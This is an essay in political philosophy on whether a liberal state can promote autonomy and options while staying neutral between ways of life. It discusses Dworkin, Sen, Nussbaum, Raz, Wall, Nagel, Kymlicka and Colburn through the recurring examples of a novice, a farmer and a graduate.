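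In *What is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) observes that people with equal incomes will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives, so an egalitarian has to decide whether to equalise resources or satisfaction. Dworkin chooses resources, and in the second part of the work he uses an imaginary auction to define when two collections of them are equal. Shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island agree to divide everything on it equally. Each of them gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer offers the island's goods for sale. He adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer, and anyone may ask him to split a lot into smaller ones. The auction ends when nobody wants to change a bid.

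The result passes Dworkin's *envy test* because nobody prefers someone else's bundle to her own. Anyone who did could have bought that bundle, since she had just as many shells. But the envy test isn't enough to make a division fair. Dworkin imagines someone trading everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then giving each person an identical pile. Nobody would envy anybody, yet a person who hates eggs and claret could fairly complain that the choice of goods favoured people with other tastes.

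In a 1987 sequel, *The Place of Liberty*, he deals with the form of the goods through the *principle of abstraction*. It requires the auctioneer to sell goods in the most abstract form possible, meaning the form that lets people fit their bids most closely to their own plans. Timber, for example, is more abstract than chairs, because people can make it into chairs or boats, depending on what they want.

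Suppose the novice, the farmer and the graduate land on the island with 60 shells each, and the only things for sale are twelve equal fields. The farmer needs six fields to support a family. The novice needs three for an enclosure and has no use for more. The graduate wants as many as she can get, because she wants to try a different trade on each.

The auctioneer could first turn the land into three finished lots: a six-field orchard, a walled garden covering three fields, and three fields with workshops on them. Each of the three people wants a different lot and gets it. Or the auctioneer could follow the principle of abstraction and sell twelve bare fields. Everyone then spends all their shells on land because there is nothing else to buy. The price settles at 180 ÷ 12 = 15 shells a field, and each person gets four fields.

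| | Fields needed | Fields received in finished lots | Fields received when sold bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Novice | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Graduate | As many as possible | 3 | 4 |

Both divisions pass the envy test. The flexible form gives the graduate a fourth trade to try. The novice gets a field she has no use for, and the farmer has two fields too few for a farm.

Dworkin has a strong reply to the farmer. If the auctioneer sells an orchard, he has decided before any bidding that one person's plan deserves half the island, and a fourth survivor who wanted to keep sheep could complain that no lot suited her. If he sells bare fields instead, each person pays what others would have bid for the same land. The farmer had as many shells as anyone else, but his plan is hard to carry out because it needs a lot of land that other people also want.

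This shows that the auction is fair in an important sense, but what a plan costs depends on who else is on the island. Suppose the farmer's brother, who wants to work the same farm, lands with another 60 shells. There are now 240 shells for twelve fields, so a field costs 20 shells and everyone's share falls to three. The brothers can pool their shells and buy six fields, which is enough for a farm if it can feed them both. Although the farmer's own share has shrunk, his plan has become possible because he found somebody to share it, which the graduate doesn't need to do for hers.

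Dividing the goods more finely, or making them more flexible, won't change this. The auctioneer can sell stone for a convent, but he can't supply the eleven other nuns it needs. Nagel's objection to primary goods therefore applies to the auction too. Flexible goods help people most when their plans consist of things that one person can buy and later exchange, and the graduate's plan consists almost entirely of such things.

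### Equal goods and unequal freedom

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different objection to measuring people's position by their goods. He argued that people with the same goods can have unequal freedom, even when they want the same life. Two farmers might have the same conception of the good, the same land and the same income, but if one of them uses a wheelchair, he can do much less with what he has, at least until somebody adapts the barn and the tractor.

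People differ in what Lowry (2009), in *Beyond Equality of What*, calls *conversion ability*, their power to achieve their ends with primary goods. Rawls sets this difference aside by assuming in his theory that all citizens have abilities within the normal range. Sen objects that such differences are everywhere. People vary in age, health, strength and sex, and also in the climate, diseases and social conditions they live with. Most of this variation is as much a matter of luck as being born rich.

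Sen therefore proposes to measure capabilities. A *functioning* is anything a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in local politics, and a *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

Defenders of goods can partly meet Sen's objection. Dworkin imagines people buying insurance against disability before they know whether they will need it. Nine, in a review of *Measuring Justice*, describes a dispute between Thomas Pogge, who defends measuring goods, and Elizabeth Anderson, who defends capabilities. Anderson argues that a standard package of goods can't give wheelchair users the wide parking spaces they need, because it takes no account of differences between people. Nine replies that the standard could apply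 to the whole car park, with spaces of different widths, but concedes that standard packages will never be quite as sensitive to individual needs as capability measures. Pogge accepts that society should make up for a natural difference when its own institutions turn it into a disadvantage. On Sen's approach, anything that reduces a person's capabilities is relevant to justice, whether or not an institution is responsible.

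Capabilities are a better measure of what people can actually do, but they make neutrality harder. Anything a person can do counts as a functioning, including, in Lowry's example, chewing spearmint gum. A government can't compare people's capabilities usefully until it knows which functionings matter and how much. Sen would use a person's own judgements of value to assess that person's capabilities, but Lowry argues that he needs a public ranking for a whole society. Rawls had objected that comparing capabilities presupposes one view of the good life. Sen replies that it doesn't, because a person's capability reflects her freedom to choose between different lives. This is a good answer to the charge that he would impose a single way of life, but it doesn't explain how a public ranking could avoid judging which parts of those lives are worth having.

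### Nussbaum's list and Lowry's limited perfectionism

Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She treats all ten as entitlements, so a person who falls below the threshold for any of them suffers an injustice, however well they do on the others.

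Nussbaum offers her list as one that people with very different views of life can endorse for political purposes, and she is willing to revise it. She also relies on the difference between having a capability and using it, so governments should ensure that people are able to play without requiring them to. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* argues that her list would work best in the role Sen proposed for his own version, as an improved account of primary goods within Rawls's theory.

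The political theorist Eric Nelson argued in 2008 that the capabilities approach cannot be neutral in the way both its founders claim. They defend capabilities as Rawls defended primary goods, as things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. Nelson thinks this claim fails for capabilities and is doubtful for primary goods too.

The novice shows how it might fail. Nussbaum's account of control over one's material environment includes being able to hold property. Before her vows, the novice has this capability and can decline to use it. Afterwards she wants to be without it, but if every citizen must stay above the threshold, the law has to preserve an option she meant to give up. Nussbaum can reply that the law has good reason to let people leave convents. This is surely true, because freedom to leave protects people who made a mistake or whose superiors mistreat them. But this reason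 puts the interests of people who may change their minds ahead of the novice's wish to bind herself. It doesn't show that she has a use for the capability.

Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, accepts that a public list of valuable opportunities is not neutral but argues that the state should draw one up anyway, for a limited purpose. He starts from Kymlicka's argument that neutrality protects vulnerable groups from unfair disadvantage. If governments judged ways of life, minorities would have to defend theirs in terms that the majority had shaped, and would tend to lose. But people with disabilities are also vulnerable, and a government that refuses to say which activities matter cannot recognise everything they are missing. Lowry argues that, for people with disabilities, the need to protect vulnerable groups is therefore a reason to depart from neutrality.

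Lowry finds that trying to draw up the list neutrally, by counting what people do, gives the wrong answers. Counting seems to work for restaurants. Millions of Americans eat at McDonald's, so a person who couldn't get in might well feel excluded from ordinary life, whereas hardly anyone eats at Charlie Trotter's, an expensive restaurant. But being stuck in traffic is also extremely common, and nobody needs traffic jams to be an equal member of society. Some activities matter a great deal within a small group, such as the deaf community, partly because they set it apart from the majority, and counting misses these. Lowry concludes that activities become common because people value them, so whoever draws up a list has to assess that value directly.

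On Lowry's account, citizens only have to list the opportunities whose loss through an impairment would seriously damage a person's inclusion or standing as an equal. They can do this without agreeing on what makes a life good. Somebody who sees little point in religious worship can agree that the opportunity to worship belongs on the list, because she can see how much it matters to others. The state may use the list only to remove obstacles that people with disabilities face, since Kymlicka's argument against subsidising good ways of life in general still applies.

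This position is more honest than claiming that the list is neutral, but it has a fairly clear drawback. Lowry expects the public to give access in residential areas much higher priority than access in the countryside, and access on land higher priority than access on ships. A farmer who uses a wheelchair would then get less help than an office worker with the same impairment, because most of his fellow citizens do not want to live on a farm. Lowry thinks this risk is acceptable because the policy will probably remove more disadvantage than it creates. If a group is large enough and loses enough, he would consider letting its members run the services for themselves.

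## Raz on autonomy and the options it requires

Lowry lets the state judge which opportunities matter for one limited purpose, while Joseph Raz lets it do so in general. In *The Morality of Freedom* he argues that governments should give people options because an autonomous life is a good life for them, and he acknowledges that this is not neutral. He therefore has to explain which options a person needs and what she needs them for.

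### Part author of a life

Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016) explains that Raz uses "autonomy" for both an achievement and a capacity. A person achieves autonomy by shaping her life through her own decisions over a lifetime, or a good part of one. She has the capacity for autonomy if the conditions for doing this are in place. For Raz, the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable, so a person who has every opportunity but drifts lacks what makes those opportunities valuable.

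The capacity has three conditions. A person needs the mental abilities to reason, make plans and understand herself to some degree. She also needs an adequate range of options, and independence, by which Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Independence is separate from the range of options because a manipulator can control someone without removing any of her options. Two people may face identical choices while only one lacks independence, because someone deliberately arranged her situation and the other's arose naturally. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz as saying that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", which concerns how people stand in relation to each other as well as what each can do.

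The philosopher Steven Wall doubts that interference matters quite so much. In *Autonomy and Options* (2025) he imagines a stranger telling you that your car will probably get damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this as a threat, then learn that builders are working overhead and he was only warning you. Your parking options are no better than you thought. Wall grants that an unjustified threat makes a person's options somewhat worse than a natural obstacle would, because it casts a shadow over the options she still has. He thinks the difference is big if the threat comes from an employer or a spouse, but tiny if it comes from a large, impersonal government.

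### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

Raz uses two imaginary cases to show what makes a range of options adequate. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit that contains enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing he decides will make much difference to his life. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her decisions matter a great deal, because any of them might get her killed, but she can think about nothing except staying alive.

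Suppose the man's food comes in twenty different tins. He can eat them in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 quintillion. If each order counts as an option, a twenty-first tin would multiply his options by 21. The woman's problem is different. She may have many routes across the island and many ways to set a trap, and another route might save her life, but it would not let her choose what her life is about.

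On Raz's account, an adequate range of options has to include choices with long-term consequences, such as friends and careers, as well as small ones, such as when to comb one's hair. It also has to leave a person free to choose for reasons other than protecting her life, by which Raz means the life she has built as well as her survival. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he follows orders, the pianist's options are inadequate even if he could live quite happily afterwards as something else, because every option except obeying would end the life he has built.

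Raz also tests whether a person's options are varied enough. People have innate drives to move around, exercise their bodies, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. An autonomous person must have options that let her use all these capacities throughout her life, and must also be able to leave any of them undeveloped.

A government cannot provide many of these options to one person at a time. A person can regularly design buildings on her own, but she can be an architect only in a society that recognises the profession. Couples can live together anywhere, but marriage requires a shared understanding of what marriage is. Life as a novice in a convent also depends on a shared understanding of that role. Raz concludes that autonomy depends on collective goods, so protecting people from coercion is not enough to secure it.

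### Why bad options add nothing

Any theory of freedom has to explain why some freedoms matter more than others, such as why a state should protect religious worship but not cruelty to animals. This is hard to explain if freedom is valuable as such. Raz explains it by how each freedom contributes to a valuable autonomous life. He writes, "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." A worthless or wicked life can be autonomous, but its autonomy does not make it any better. A person therefore needs only morally acceptable options, and loses nothing of value when a bad one disappears.

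He defends this partly through an account of what it is to want something. Raz thinks a man who wants to spend his days counting pebbles on a beach must believe there is something good about doing so. If there isn't, his desire rests on a false belief, and satisfying it does not serve his interests. Wall largely agrees, but allows that someone might just want to count pebbles, without thinking he has any reason to, and might benefit from getting what he wants.

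On this account, a state may discourage or remove bad options, provided it respects basic liberties. The account also implies that no one can tell how much a larger option set has helped a person without judging whether the new options are good. If a town gains ten casinos, its residents have more options, but for Raz, whether they have gained anything depends on the value of gambling.

Raz argues that autonomy matters to everyone in a society where people are expected to choose their own work, partners and homes, including those who would rather follow their parents or their priest. Somebody who cannot choose will fare badly there, and Raz writes that "there is no other way to prosper in such a society." He does not claim that people have always needed autonomy. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Raz's essays *Ethics in the Public Domain* in the London Review of Books, reports that Raz sees value in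 all kinds of relatively closed cultures and denies that a good life requires the freedoms typical of modern liberal ones.

In a village that sends one daughter from each family to the convent as a matter of course, a daughter might become a contented nun without ever having chosen to. In the novice's country, almost everyone who enters a convent does so by choice, and a woman who had let others decide for her would probably find it harder to stay. The farmer also needs to be able to say why he is staying, now that companies are offering his neighbours jobs in the city.

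The argument gives people in a society full of choices a good reason to learn to choose, but it gives a government a much weaker reason to create more choices. The more a government arranges life around choosing, the worse things go for people who are bad at it, so a policy of expanding choice would help to create the need used to justify it. Showing that such a society is better than a more settled one requires a separate argument.

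### Liberal without being neutral

Raz's state takes sides twice. It treats autonomy as part of a good life for its citizens, and it decides which of their options are worth having. This breaks neutrality of justification, and Raz sees no reason to apologise for it, since he also thinks strict neutrality is impossible. (Writers usually call his position perfectionist liberalism, although Raz himself rejected the label.)

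Raz thinks a state like this isn't free to push everyone towards whatever life its officials admire, because of *value pluralism*, the view that many different ways of life are good and that a person cannot combine them all. Floyd (2017), in *Raz on Practical Reason and Political Morality*, gives the example of being a nun and being a mother. Raz adds that such options are often *incommensurable*, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If medicine and law are incommensurable careers, a government that wants its citizens to live well has no reason to steer them all into medicine. It should make a range of good lives available and let people choose.

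Floyd lists three duties that Raz derives from autonomy: to tolerate one another, to help everyone develop the mental abilities that autonomy requires, and to provide everyone with an adequate range of options. The duty to provide options is very demanding. Raz would have the state support minority religions, cultures and art forms as long as some group would benefit from them, and would often give small groups disproportionate help. He would do so even if this transformed a neighbourhood or ended a much-loved practice. He also thinks that because taxation is coercive, it is justified only insofar as it promotes and protects autonomy for everyone.

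Raz's principles could help the novice. A government that pays for career training only because hospitals need nurses has a neutral reason for ignoring her. Under Raz's principles, a minister who judges the religious life to be valuable has a duty to help keep it available, and the small size of her order counts in favour of extra help. So a state that openly judges ways of life may do more for an unpopular one than a state that refuses to judge. But if the minister decided that a life of enclosure and obedience had no value, the duty would lapse, whereas neutrality of justification would forbid him to act on that judgement.

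### Wall's case against as many options as possible

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall accepts much of Raz's view. He treats autonomy as one component of well-being among several, and assumes that it benefits people whether or not they care about it. He also thinks that someone who always gets what she would have chosen, but never has any control over whether she gets it, lacks something that options would help provide.

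Wall rejects the conclusion that people should have as many options as possible. Ten nearly identical jobs may be worth less than five very different ones, so he supposes that someone has worked out how to combine the number and variety of a person's options into one score, which he calls *robustness*. He argues that it would be a mistake to make everyone's option set as robust as possible, even if such a score existed and we ignored the effects on other people.

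People have an interest in being able to bind themselves. Two people who marry as equals give up some future options, and most couples regard this as part of living on their own terms. If each of them should always have the most robust set of options available, their marriage would be a problem. A government cannot solve this by making every commitment easy to escape, because that would keep more options open next year by removing the option of committing oneself this year. Anyone who values that option has to accept that a person's later options need only be adequate.

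Wall thinks there are limits to how far people may bind themselves. He discusses John Stuart Mill's view that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely and were nevertheless enslaved by them. If Mill is right, Wall says, these women chose their lives autonomously but did not go on to live autonomously. He thinks living autonomously matters more for well-being than choosing autonomously, so he distinguishes a marriage that leaves enough choice afterwards from one that doesn't. The novice's vows of lifelong obedience are a hard case for him, because she chooses them freely but they might leave her with fewer significant decisions than an adequate range requires. If so, his theory gives her a reason, which she does not recognise, not to enter the convent.

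The other reason against maximising robustness is that some options are what Wall calls *enticing*, meaning that people tend to take them once they can. His extreme example is Ulysses and the sirens, whose song no human can resist. Ordinary temptations are weaker, but a person may still know in advance that some option would lead her away from plans she cares about. Adding that option would make her set of options more robust but could set back her autonomy.

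Wall is careful not to push this argument too far. People also have an interest in meeting new ways of living that might change their plans, including some enticing ones. If the farmer takes the job in the city, he may have given in to the salary, or he may have discovered that he never much liked farming. It could be hard for him to tell which, and harder still for a government. Wall claims only that an enticing option *sometimes* does more harm than good to a person's autonomy. That is enough to refute the idea that a more robust set of options always serves autonomy better.

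Raz therefore also judges a set of options by its quality, which counting the options cannot measure. Part of that quality is how well the options serve the person's own outlook, since excellent options that do not interest her will not help her to lead her own life. The rest is how good the options actually are.

### The farmer's vital option

People may need an adequate set of options rather than the largest possible one. Raz's test of adequacy requires options that exercise all the capacities people have an innate drive to use. Wall objects that a community can pass this test without supporting autonomy, as he thinks the Old Order Amish do, although he concedes that a longer list of drives might fix this. He also objects that the test is based on drives all humans share, which take different forms in different people. Two people may both need to occupy their minds, but one does it by playing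 chess and the other by breeding sheep. We would have to consider each person separately to find out whether they have enough options.

An adequate set of options doesn't have to be the best one. Wall imagines that Henry already has enough options and that we could provide another that would interest him. Concern for Henry's autonomy is a reason to provide it, as long as it wouldn't tempt him away from his plans or distort his decisions, though the burden on others may be a reason not to. So Wall agrees with the maximisers that people can benefit from options beyond an adequate set.

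A different approach is to guarantee everyone a choice in the most important areas of life. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a liberal consensus that these include politics, intimate relationships, public expression, associates and occupation. Wall objects that a person can have plenty of choice in each of these areas and still lack the option he most needs.

Wall gives the example of a man who has organised his life around family farming when market pressure puts family farms out of business. Wall calls the options a person needs to go on living his chosen life *vital options*. Suppose the training scheme opens twenty new occupations to the farmer in the same year that cheap imports close the farms in his valley. He now has nineteen more occupations open to him than before, and a wide choice by any standard, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall supports this by quoting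 Raz, who says that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to drop it and take up a substitute.

Wall therefore says that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side. It must protect some existing ways of life from rapid economic and cultural change while leaving room for new ones. These aims conflict, and Wall suspects that no option set may be adequate for every member of a modern society. For example, if the government keeps the farm going by restricting who may buy land or by taxing imports, the graduate may find fewer new businesses to work for, and she can say that moving between careers is *her* vital option.

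Wall distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it, which exists only if the interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others. The farmer's interest in keeping his farm therefore does not by itself entitle him to it. Wall proposes no formula for deciding when an interest is weighty enough, though he suggests that a claim is stronger when the option would be hard to replace and when many people share the interest. A society may decide that saving family farms costs too much, but he argues that it has then put its economic interests ahead of some people's autonomy, and should not console itself by pointing to the other options it has given them.

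This seems right, but it is awkward for a government that hoped to avoid judging between ways of life. Vital options depend on each person's existing commitments, so officials who protect them start from people's own conceptions of the good rather than a general list. But when two people's vital options conflict, somebody has to decide whose commitment matters more. If they decide by how long and deep each commitment is, the farmer will usually win, because the graduate has tried to avoid long, deep commitments.

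### Gauguin and the value of bad options

Wall also thinks Raz is too quick to dismiss bad options. Even a worthless option may contribute something if a person rejects it, since she then decides what not to do as well as what to do. Wall recognises that this argument has limits, because people have plenty of chances to choose badly without the government's help, and adding worthless options will not improve a set that already has many good ones.

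Wall's stronger argument concerns options that are valuable but wrong. His example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's portrait of Paul Gauguin, which Williams did not offer as an accurate biography. In it, Gauguin abandons his family to paint his masterpieces in Polynesia. He treats his family immorally, but painting is a worthwhile pursuit, and after all he has put into his art he may have no other way to continue the life he has chosen. Wall concludes that leaving is probably a vital option for Gauguin, and that he has an interest in being able to do it. But he has no claim to it, because nobody has a claim to treat others wrongly.

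Wall can accept Raz's principle that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. He points out that one can pursue something good in a bad way, and that Gauguin's life would have been better still if he could have painted as well without leaving. Raz might answer that Gauguin needs the option of painting, which is morally acceptable. That would be a good answer if Gauguin could paint his masterpieces at home, but in Williams's story he can't, so anyone who removes the wrongful option of leaving also removes the valuable option of painting them.

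Enoch (2025), in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, likewise concludes that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options do not matter. If Wall and Enoch are right, the state cannot simply exclude bad options and consider only the rest. It still needs to know how good or bad each option is, as well as what the option means to the person who wants it, which requires even more judgement than Raz's version.

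### Why reasonable citizens might not pay

Floyd argues that Raz's account of how people should make decisions undermines the duty to provide options. For Raz, people act reasonably when they pursue things that are genuinely valuable. But many valuable things are incommensurable, so a person usually has several reasonable choices and may pick among them according to her tastes and existing goals.

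Suppose a taxpayer loves opera and has no interest in a minority art form that will disappear without public money. If the two are incommensurable, she makes no mistake by caring only about opera. Most voters will also, by definition, prefer something other than the minority art. Their existing goals strengthen this tendency, because Raz holds that people have more reason to pursue a goal the more time and effort they put into it. Floyd adds what Raz calls competitive pluralism, which means that commitment to one valuable way of life often makes people hostile to its rivals. He concludes that citizens who are reasonable by Raz's standards will probably vote for less support than Raz's political morality requires.

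An obvious reply is that providing options is a moral duty, and people can recognise a duty to support things they don't personally enjoy, as many childless people do when they vote for schools. Floyd considers Raz's arguments about the relative force of moral and non-moral reasons and finds that the conflict remains. Even if he is wrong about what reasonable citizens owe each other, he has identified a practical danger. Voters are likely to fund the options they would use themselves, and few will vote to fund the novice's order.

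### Nagel's dilemma

Nagel objects that Raz's justification of liberal rights depends on value pluralism, which many people reject. On Nagel's reading, Raz values these rights because they help people live well, whereas Rawls regards respecting them as part of treating people as equals, whether or not it improves their lives. Nagel admits that Raz's view is in one way easier to understand, since it has always been puzzling why a person's rights should matter more than her welfare.

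The difficulty is clearest with religious fundamentalists, whose communities Raz wants the state to support. They believe theirs is the one true way to live. Raz thinks they are mistaken, but that their communities still offer one good form of life among many. He would not let them stop members from leaving or deny children the education they need to live elsewhere. He nevertheless hopes for a political society that includes all its communities and "belongs to none of them".

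Nagel replies that Raz faces a dilemma. If the political framework rests on value pluralism, then people who accept value pluralism are imposing their framework on everyone else. If it rests on a principle of right that all the communities have reason to accept, then Raz is wrong to say that it is merely a means of promoting well-being. Nagel accepts that any justification of liberalism, including his own, imposes toleration on some people who reject its values. He argues only that a principle of equal respect can win wider agreement than a theory of the good life.

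This is a strong objection to the claim that the society belongs to none of its communities. It has less force against Raz's theory as a whole, because Raz never tried to justify the state in terms that everyone could accept. He can say that value pluralism is true and that a government should act on the truth. But he cannot offer the novice support on her own terms. She may believe that the religious life is the highest there is, while the government would fund her order because it considers that life one good option among many.

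Raz hopes that living together under tolerant institutions would gradually change such communities until they came to support those institutions. Rawls has a similar hope, on Kis's reading, but Raz can admit it because he never promised neutrality. The novice's superiors would still have good reason to check the conditions attached to the grant.

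## Whether a state can promote autonomy without ranking ways of life

Raz accepts that a state which promotes autonomy favours some ways of life over others. Other liberals have hoped that a state could give people a wide choice, or help them to decide for themselves, without taking a view on which lives they should choose. If that position is coherent, a government could keep much of what Raz wanted without judging which options are good.

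### Dworkin's case for subsidising art

Ronald Dworkin tested this position on public arts funding in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?*, an essay in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). A subsidy for opera seems to violate his principle of neutrality, and he agrees that no government may defend one by claiming that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. He therefore defends it by appealing to the culture as a whole.

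Hume (2024) explains in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* that Dworkin thinks of a culture as something like a shared language, which can be richer or poorer. People use it to make sense of their lives even if they never visit a gallery. Popular entertainment also borrows from high art, so someone who has never been to an opera may enjoy a film score that draws heavily on opera. Dworkin wants the state to protect a cultural structure that "multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value", because he thinks it is better for people to have "complexity and depth in the forms of life" open to them.

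This is nearly the argument that more options favour no way of life, applied to a whole culture. The state adds possibilities, and people choose whether to take them up. Bernard Williams, reviewing the collection *A Matter of Principle* in the London Review of Books, notes the condition that the state must not support one kind of art as more excellent than another.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a ministry can afford an experimental theatre or the city's tenth orchestra, but not both. Officials must decide which adds more distinct possibilities and whether those possibilities have any value, since otherwise ten thousand new ringtones would serve equally well. Murray, in *Liberalism, Art, and Funding*, helps somewhat by distinguishing aesthetic from moral value, which he thinks Dworkin's critics mostly fail to do. An official can judge that a play is good without judging that a life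 spent at the theatre is better than a life spent on a farm. This seems right, and theatre critics regularly make such judgments. But Dworkin still relies on the claim that complexity and depth are good things to have available. The novice might agree about depth but think that complexity hinders it.

### Brighouse on suspicion

The philosopher Harry Brighouse objected in 1995 that arts funding breaks two rules that any just liberal state must follow. Murray sets them out. The first, *neutrality of intent*, is another name for neutrality of aim. The second, *publicity*, requires that citizens be able to inspect the government's real reasons and see that it is acting justly.

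Brighouse applies the second rule strictly to spending that justice doesn't require. The government should leave little room for reasonable suspicion that its stated reasons aren't its real ones. Art invites this suspicion because people speak of Christian art, Muslim art and communist art, whereas they don't associate highways with a particular way of life. If a cathedral choir gets a grant, a Muslim taxpayer can't easily tell whether the ministry wanted to enrich the culture or promote Christianity. Brighouse also considers using art to enliven a poor city, but replies that justice calls for redistributing wealth and letting the residents decide how to use it.

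Hume thinks that Brighouse applies a double standard. People who live in the path of a new highway often suspect that officials have sacrificed them for somebody else's convenience, yet few philosophers conclude that a liberal state may not build roads. That is a fair reply, although it is much harder for a sceptic to check whether a culture has become richer than to count the cars on a road.

Hume then offers a different justification, which he calls cultural literacy. Art helps people understand lives unlike their own. Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, for example, gives white readers some sense of what it might have been like to be a Black man in America under segregation. Everybody, including people who never read novels, benefits from living among others who can understand them. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, objects that art rarely produces such shared benefits, because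 a gallery can charge for entry. Hume answers that cheap train tickets also benefit individual passengers, yet still make the air cleaner for everyone.

This is a better reason than Dworkin's for a government that wants to stay neutral, because even the novice gains if her neighbours understand why somebody would enter a convent. But it isn't a reason to multiply options. A novel can help a person understand a way of life without making her any more able to lead it, and cultural literacy would justify funding the novel even if nobody wanted to live that way.

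In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Nagel argues that reasonable people can agree that some things are good in themselves even if they disagree about which things these are (quoted in ArtsJournal 2026). He thinks this agreement is enough to justify ordinary tax support for a society's efforts to find them. The novice and the opera lover could both accept this and still disagree about what to fund. Nagel doesn't claim to be neutral about that. He holds that a society should foster the best of what people can create, and that this matters just as much as spreading what is merely good enough (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

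### Why a life needs its owner's endorsement

Dworkin later looked for a deeper foundation in his lectures *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), which he revised for *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He treats living as a challenge that a person can meet well or badly, like a performance, and concludes that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. He contrasts this with an additive view, on which a friendship or a faith can improve her life without her endorsement, and improves it more with it. If Dworkin is right, forcing the graduate into a convent would not improve her life even if the religious life were the best there is.

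A subtler government might hide the alternatives and wait for people to endorse whatever remained. Dworkin also rejects this, because he does not think officials can make a challenge more worth meeting by narrowing and simplifying it beforehand. That is a good reason not to take options away, but very little reason to keep adding them. The farmer already endorses his life, and he needed only a few alternatives to do so.

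The view that something can improve a person's life only if she endorses it is also a view about what makes a life go well. A parent who believes that baptism benefits an infant disagrees with it, since the infant cannot yet endorse anything. Dworkin can accept that his view is controversial, because he wanted to connect liberal politics to a view of how to live. He also allowed the state to judge ways of life more than his earlier essay suggests. In a footnote to the lectures, he wrote that once a state has met the requirements of justice, nothing in his argument stops it from funding art that would otherwise perish, on the ground that art improves the value of the lives available.

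### Kymlicka on the freedom to revise one's aims

In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), Kymlicka argues that a person's deepest interest is in leading a life that really is good, which may not be the life she now believes to be good. She therefore needs the freedom and information to examine her beliefs and change them. She also needs to live by her own beliefs, since a life does not go better when someone else runs it according to values she rejects. His chapter *Dworkin on Freedom and Culture* (2004) calls the freedom to examine and change one's beliefs "rational revisability". It also discusses culture as a "context of choice", meaning that people find their options in the culture around them.

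A state that accepts this has a reason to keep a range of options available, and Kymlicka wants citizens rather than officials to judge which options deserve support. In an article published the same year as his book, he suggests tax credits for people who contribute to cultural projects they choose.

Suppose a town gives each of its 10,000 adults a £50 credit. If 7,000 people give theirs to sports clubs, 2,900 to the theatre and 100 to the novice's order, the clubs receive £350,000, the theatre £145,000 and the order £5,000. No official has ranked these options. But if the order can't survive on £5,000, somebody still has to decide whether the town has an adequate range of options without it. Officials need a view about which losses matter if they step in, and the range depends on what is popular if they don't.

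Kymlicka's starting point is more modest than Raz's, because a person can admit that she might be mistaken without thinking that choosing is good in itself. But it serves the graduate better than the novice, who can reply, as the ascetic did to Buchanan, that she may be wrong about God and still wants to settle the question.

Protecting people's freedom to revise their conception of the good can also bring the state into conflict with communities that try to settle that conception for their members. Tanchuk (2014), in *Justifying Bill 18*, criticises Kymlicka's position by examining a law in Manitoba, Canada, that gave students in religious schools the right to form gay-straight alliances. The law gave students an option without compelling anyone to join, but religious opponents still considered it an unjustified imposition. Even if the law was right, as many people would think, it changed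 what these schools could be.

### Colburn on first-order and second-order values

The most direct attempt to combine autonomy with neutrality is by Ben Colburn. Colburn (2010), in *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, defends a state that ought to promote autonomy and ought not to promote any other value. By autonomy he means that a person decides for herself what a valuable life is and lives in accordance with her decision. Since autonomy is itself a value, the position looks like a contradiction. He tries to remove it by distinguishing two kinds of value, using three imaginary people:

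- Anne believes that the only valuable thing in life is to play Bach's Cello Suites flawlessly.
- Barbara believes that what is valuable is the satisfaction of desire.
- Carol believes that it is valuable to follow your parents' values.

Anne has told us everything we need to know to promote what she values, but to promote what Barbara values, we also need to know what each person desires. Barbara's statement contains a variable that we can't replace with anything specific. If she wants tea, tea will satisfy her, but she never claimed that tea is valuable for everybody. Carol's statement also contains a variable, but hers stands for other people's judgements about what is valuable. Colburn calls values like Carol's *second-order* and values like Anne's and Barbara's *first-order*.

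On Colburn's definition, autonomy is a second-order value because it refers to whatever the person herself judges to be valuable. He argues that anti-perfectionists should object only when a state promotes first-order values. Rawls lists medieval Catholicism, utilitarianism and the liberalisms of Kant and Mill as doctrines that a state should not promote, and Colburn considers the values in all of them first-order.

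Carol's value is also second-order, and a state that made people follow their parents' values would be terrible. Colburn replies that a state committed to autonomy could not do this, because people would no longer be deciding for themselves. He also argues that autonomy is the only credible reason to be an anti-perfectionist. Anyone who wants the state to stay out of disputes about how to live should therefore be willing to let it promote autonomy.

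Porter (2011), in *Colburn on Anti-Perfectionism and Autonomy*, answers that autonomy is less empty than Colburn's definition suggests. Let *V*(*p*) stand for whatever person *p* judges to be valuable. Colburn's variable allows *V*(*p*) to be prayer for the novice and variety for the graduate. But merely living by *V*(*p*) can't be enough, since *p* might have acquired her values under hypnosis. A state that wants to promote autonomy has to promote something longer:

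*p* lives by *V*(*p*), **and** nobody manipulated *p* into *V*(*p*), **and** *p* is at least minimally rational, **and** *p*'s choices are not forced.

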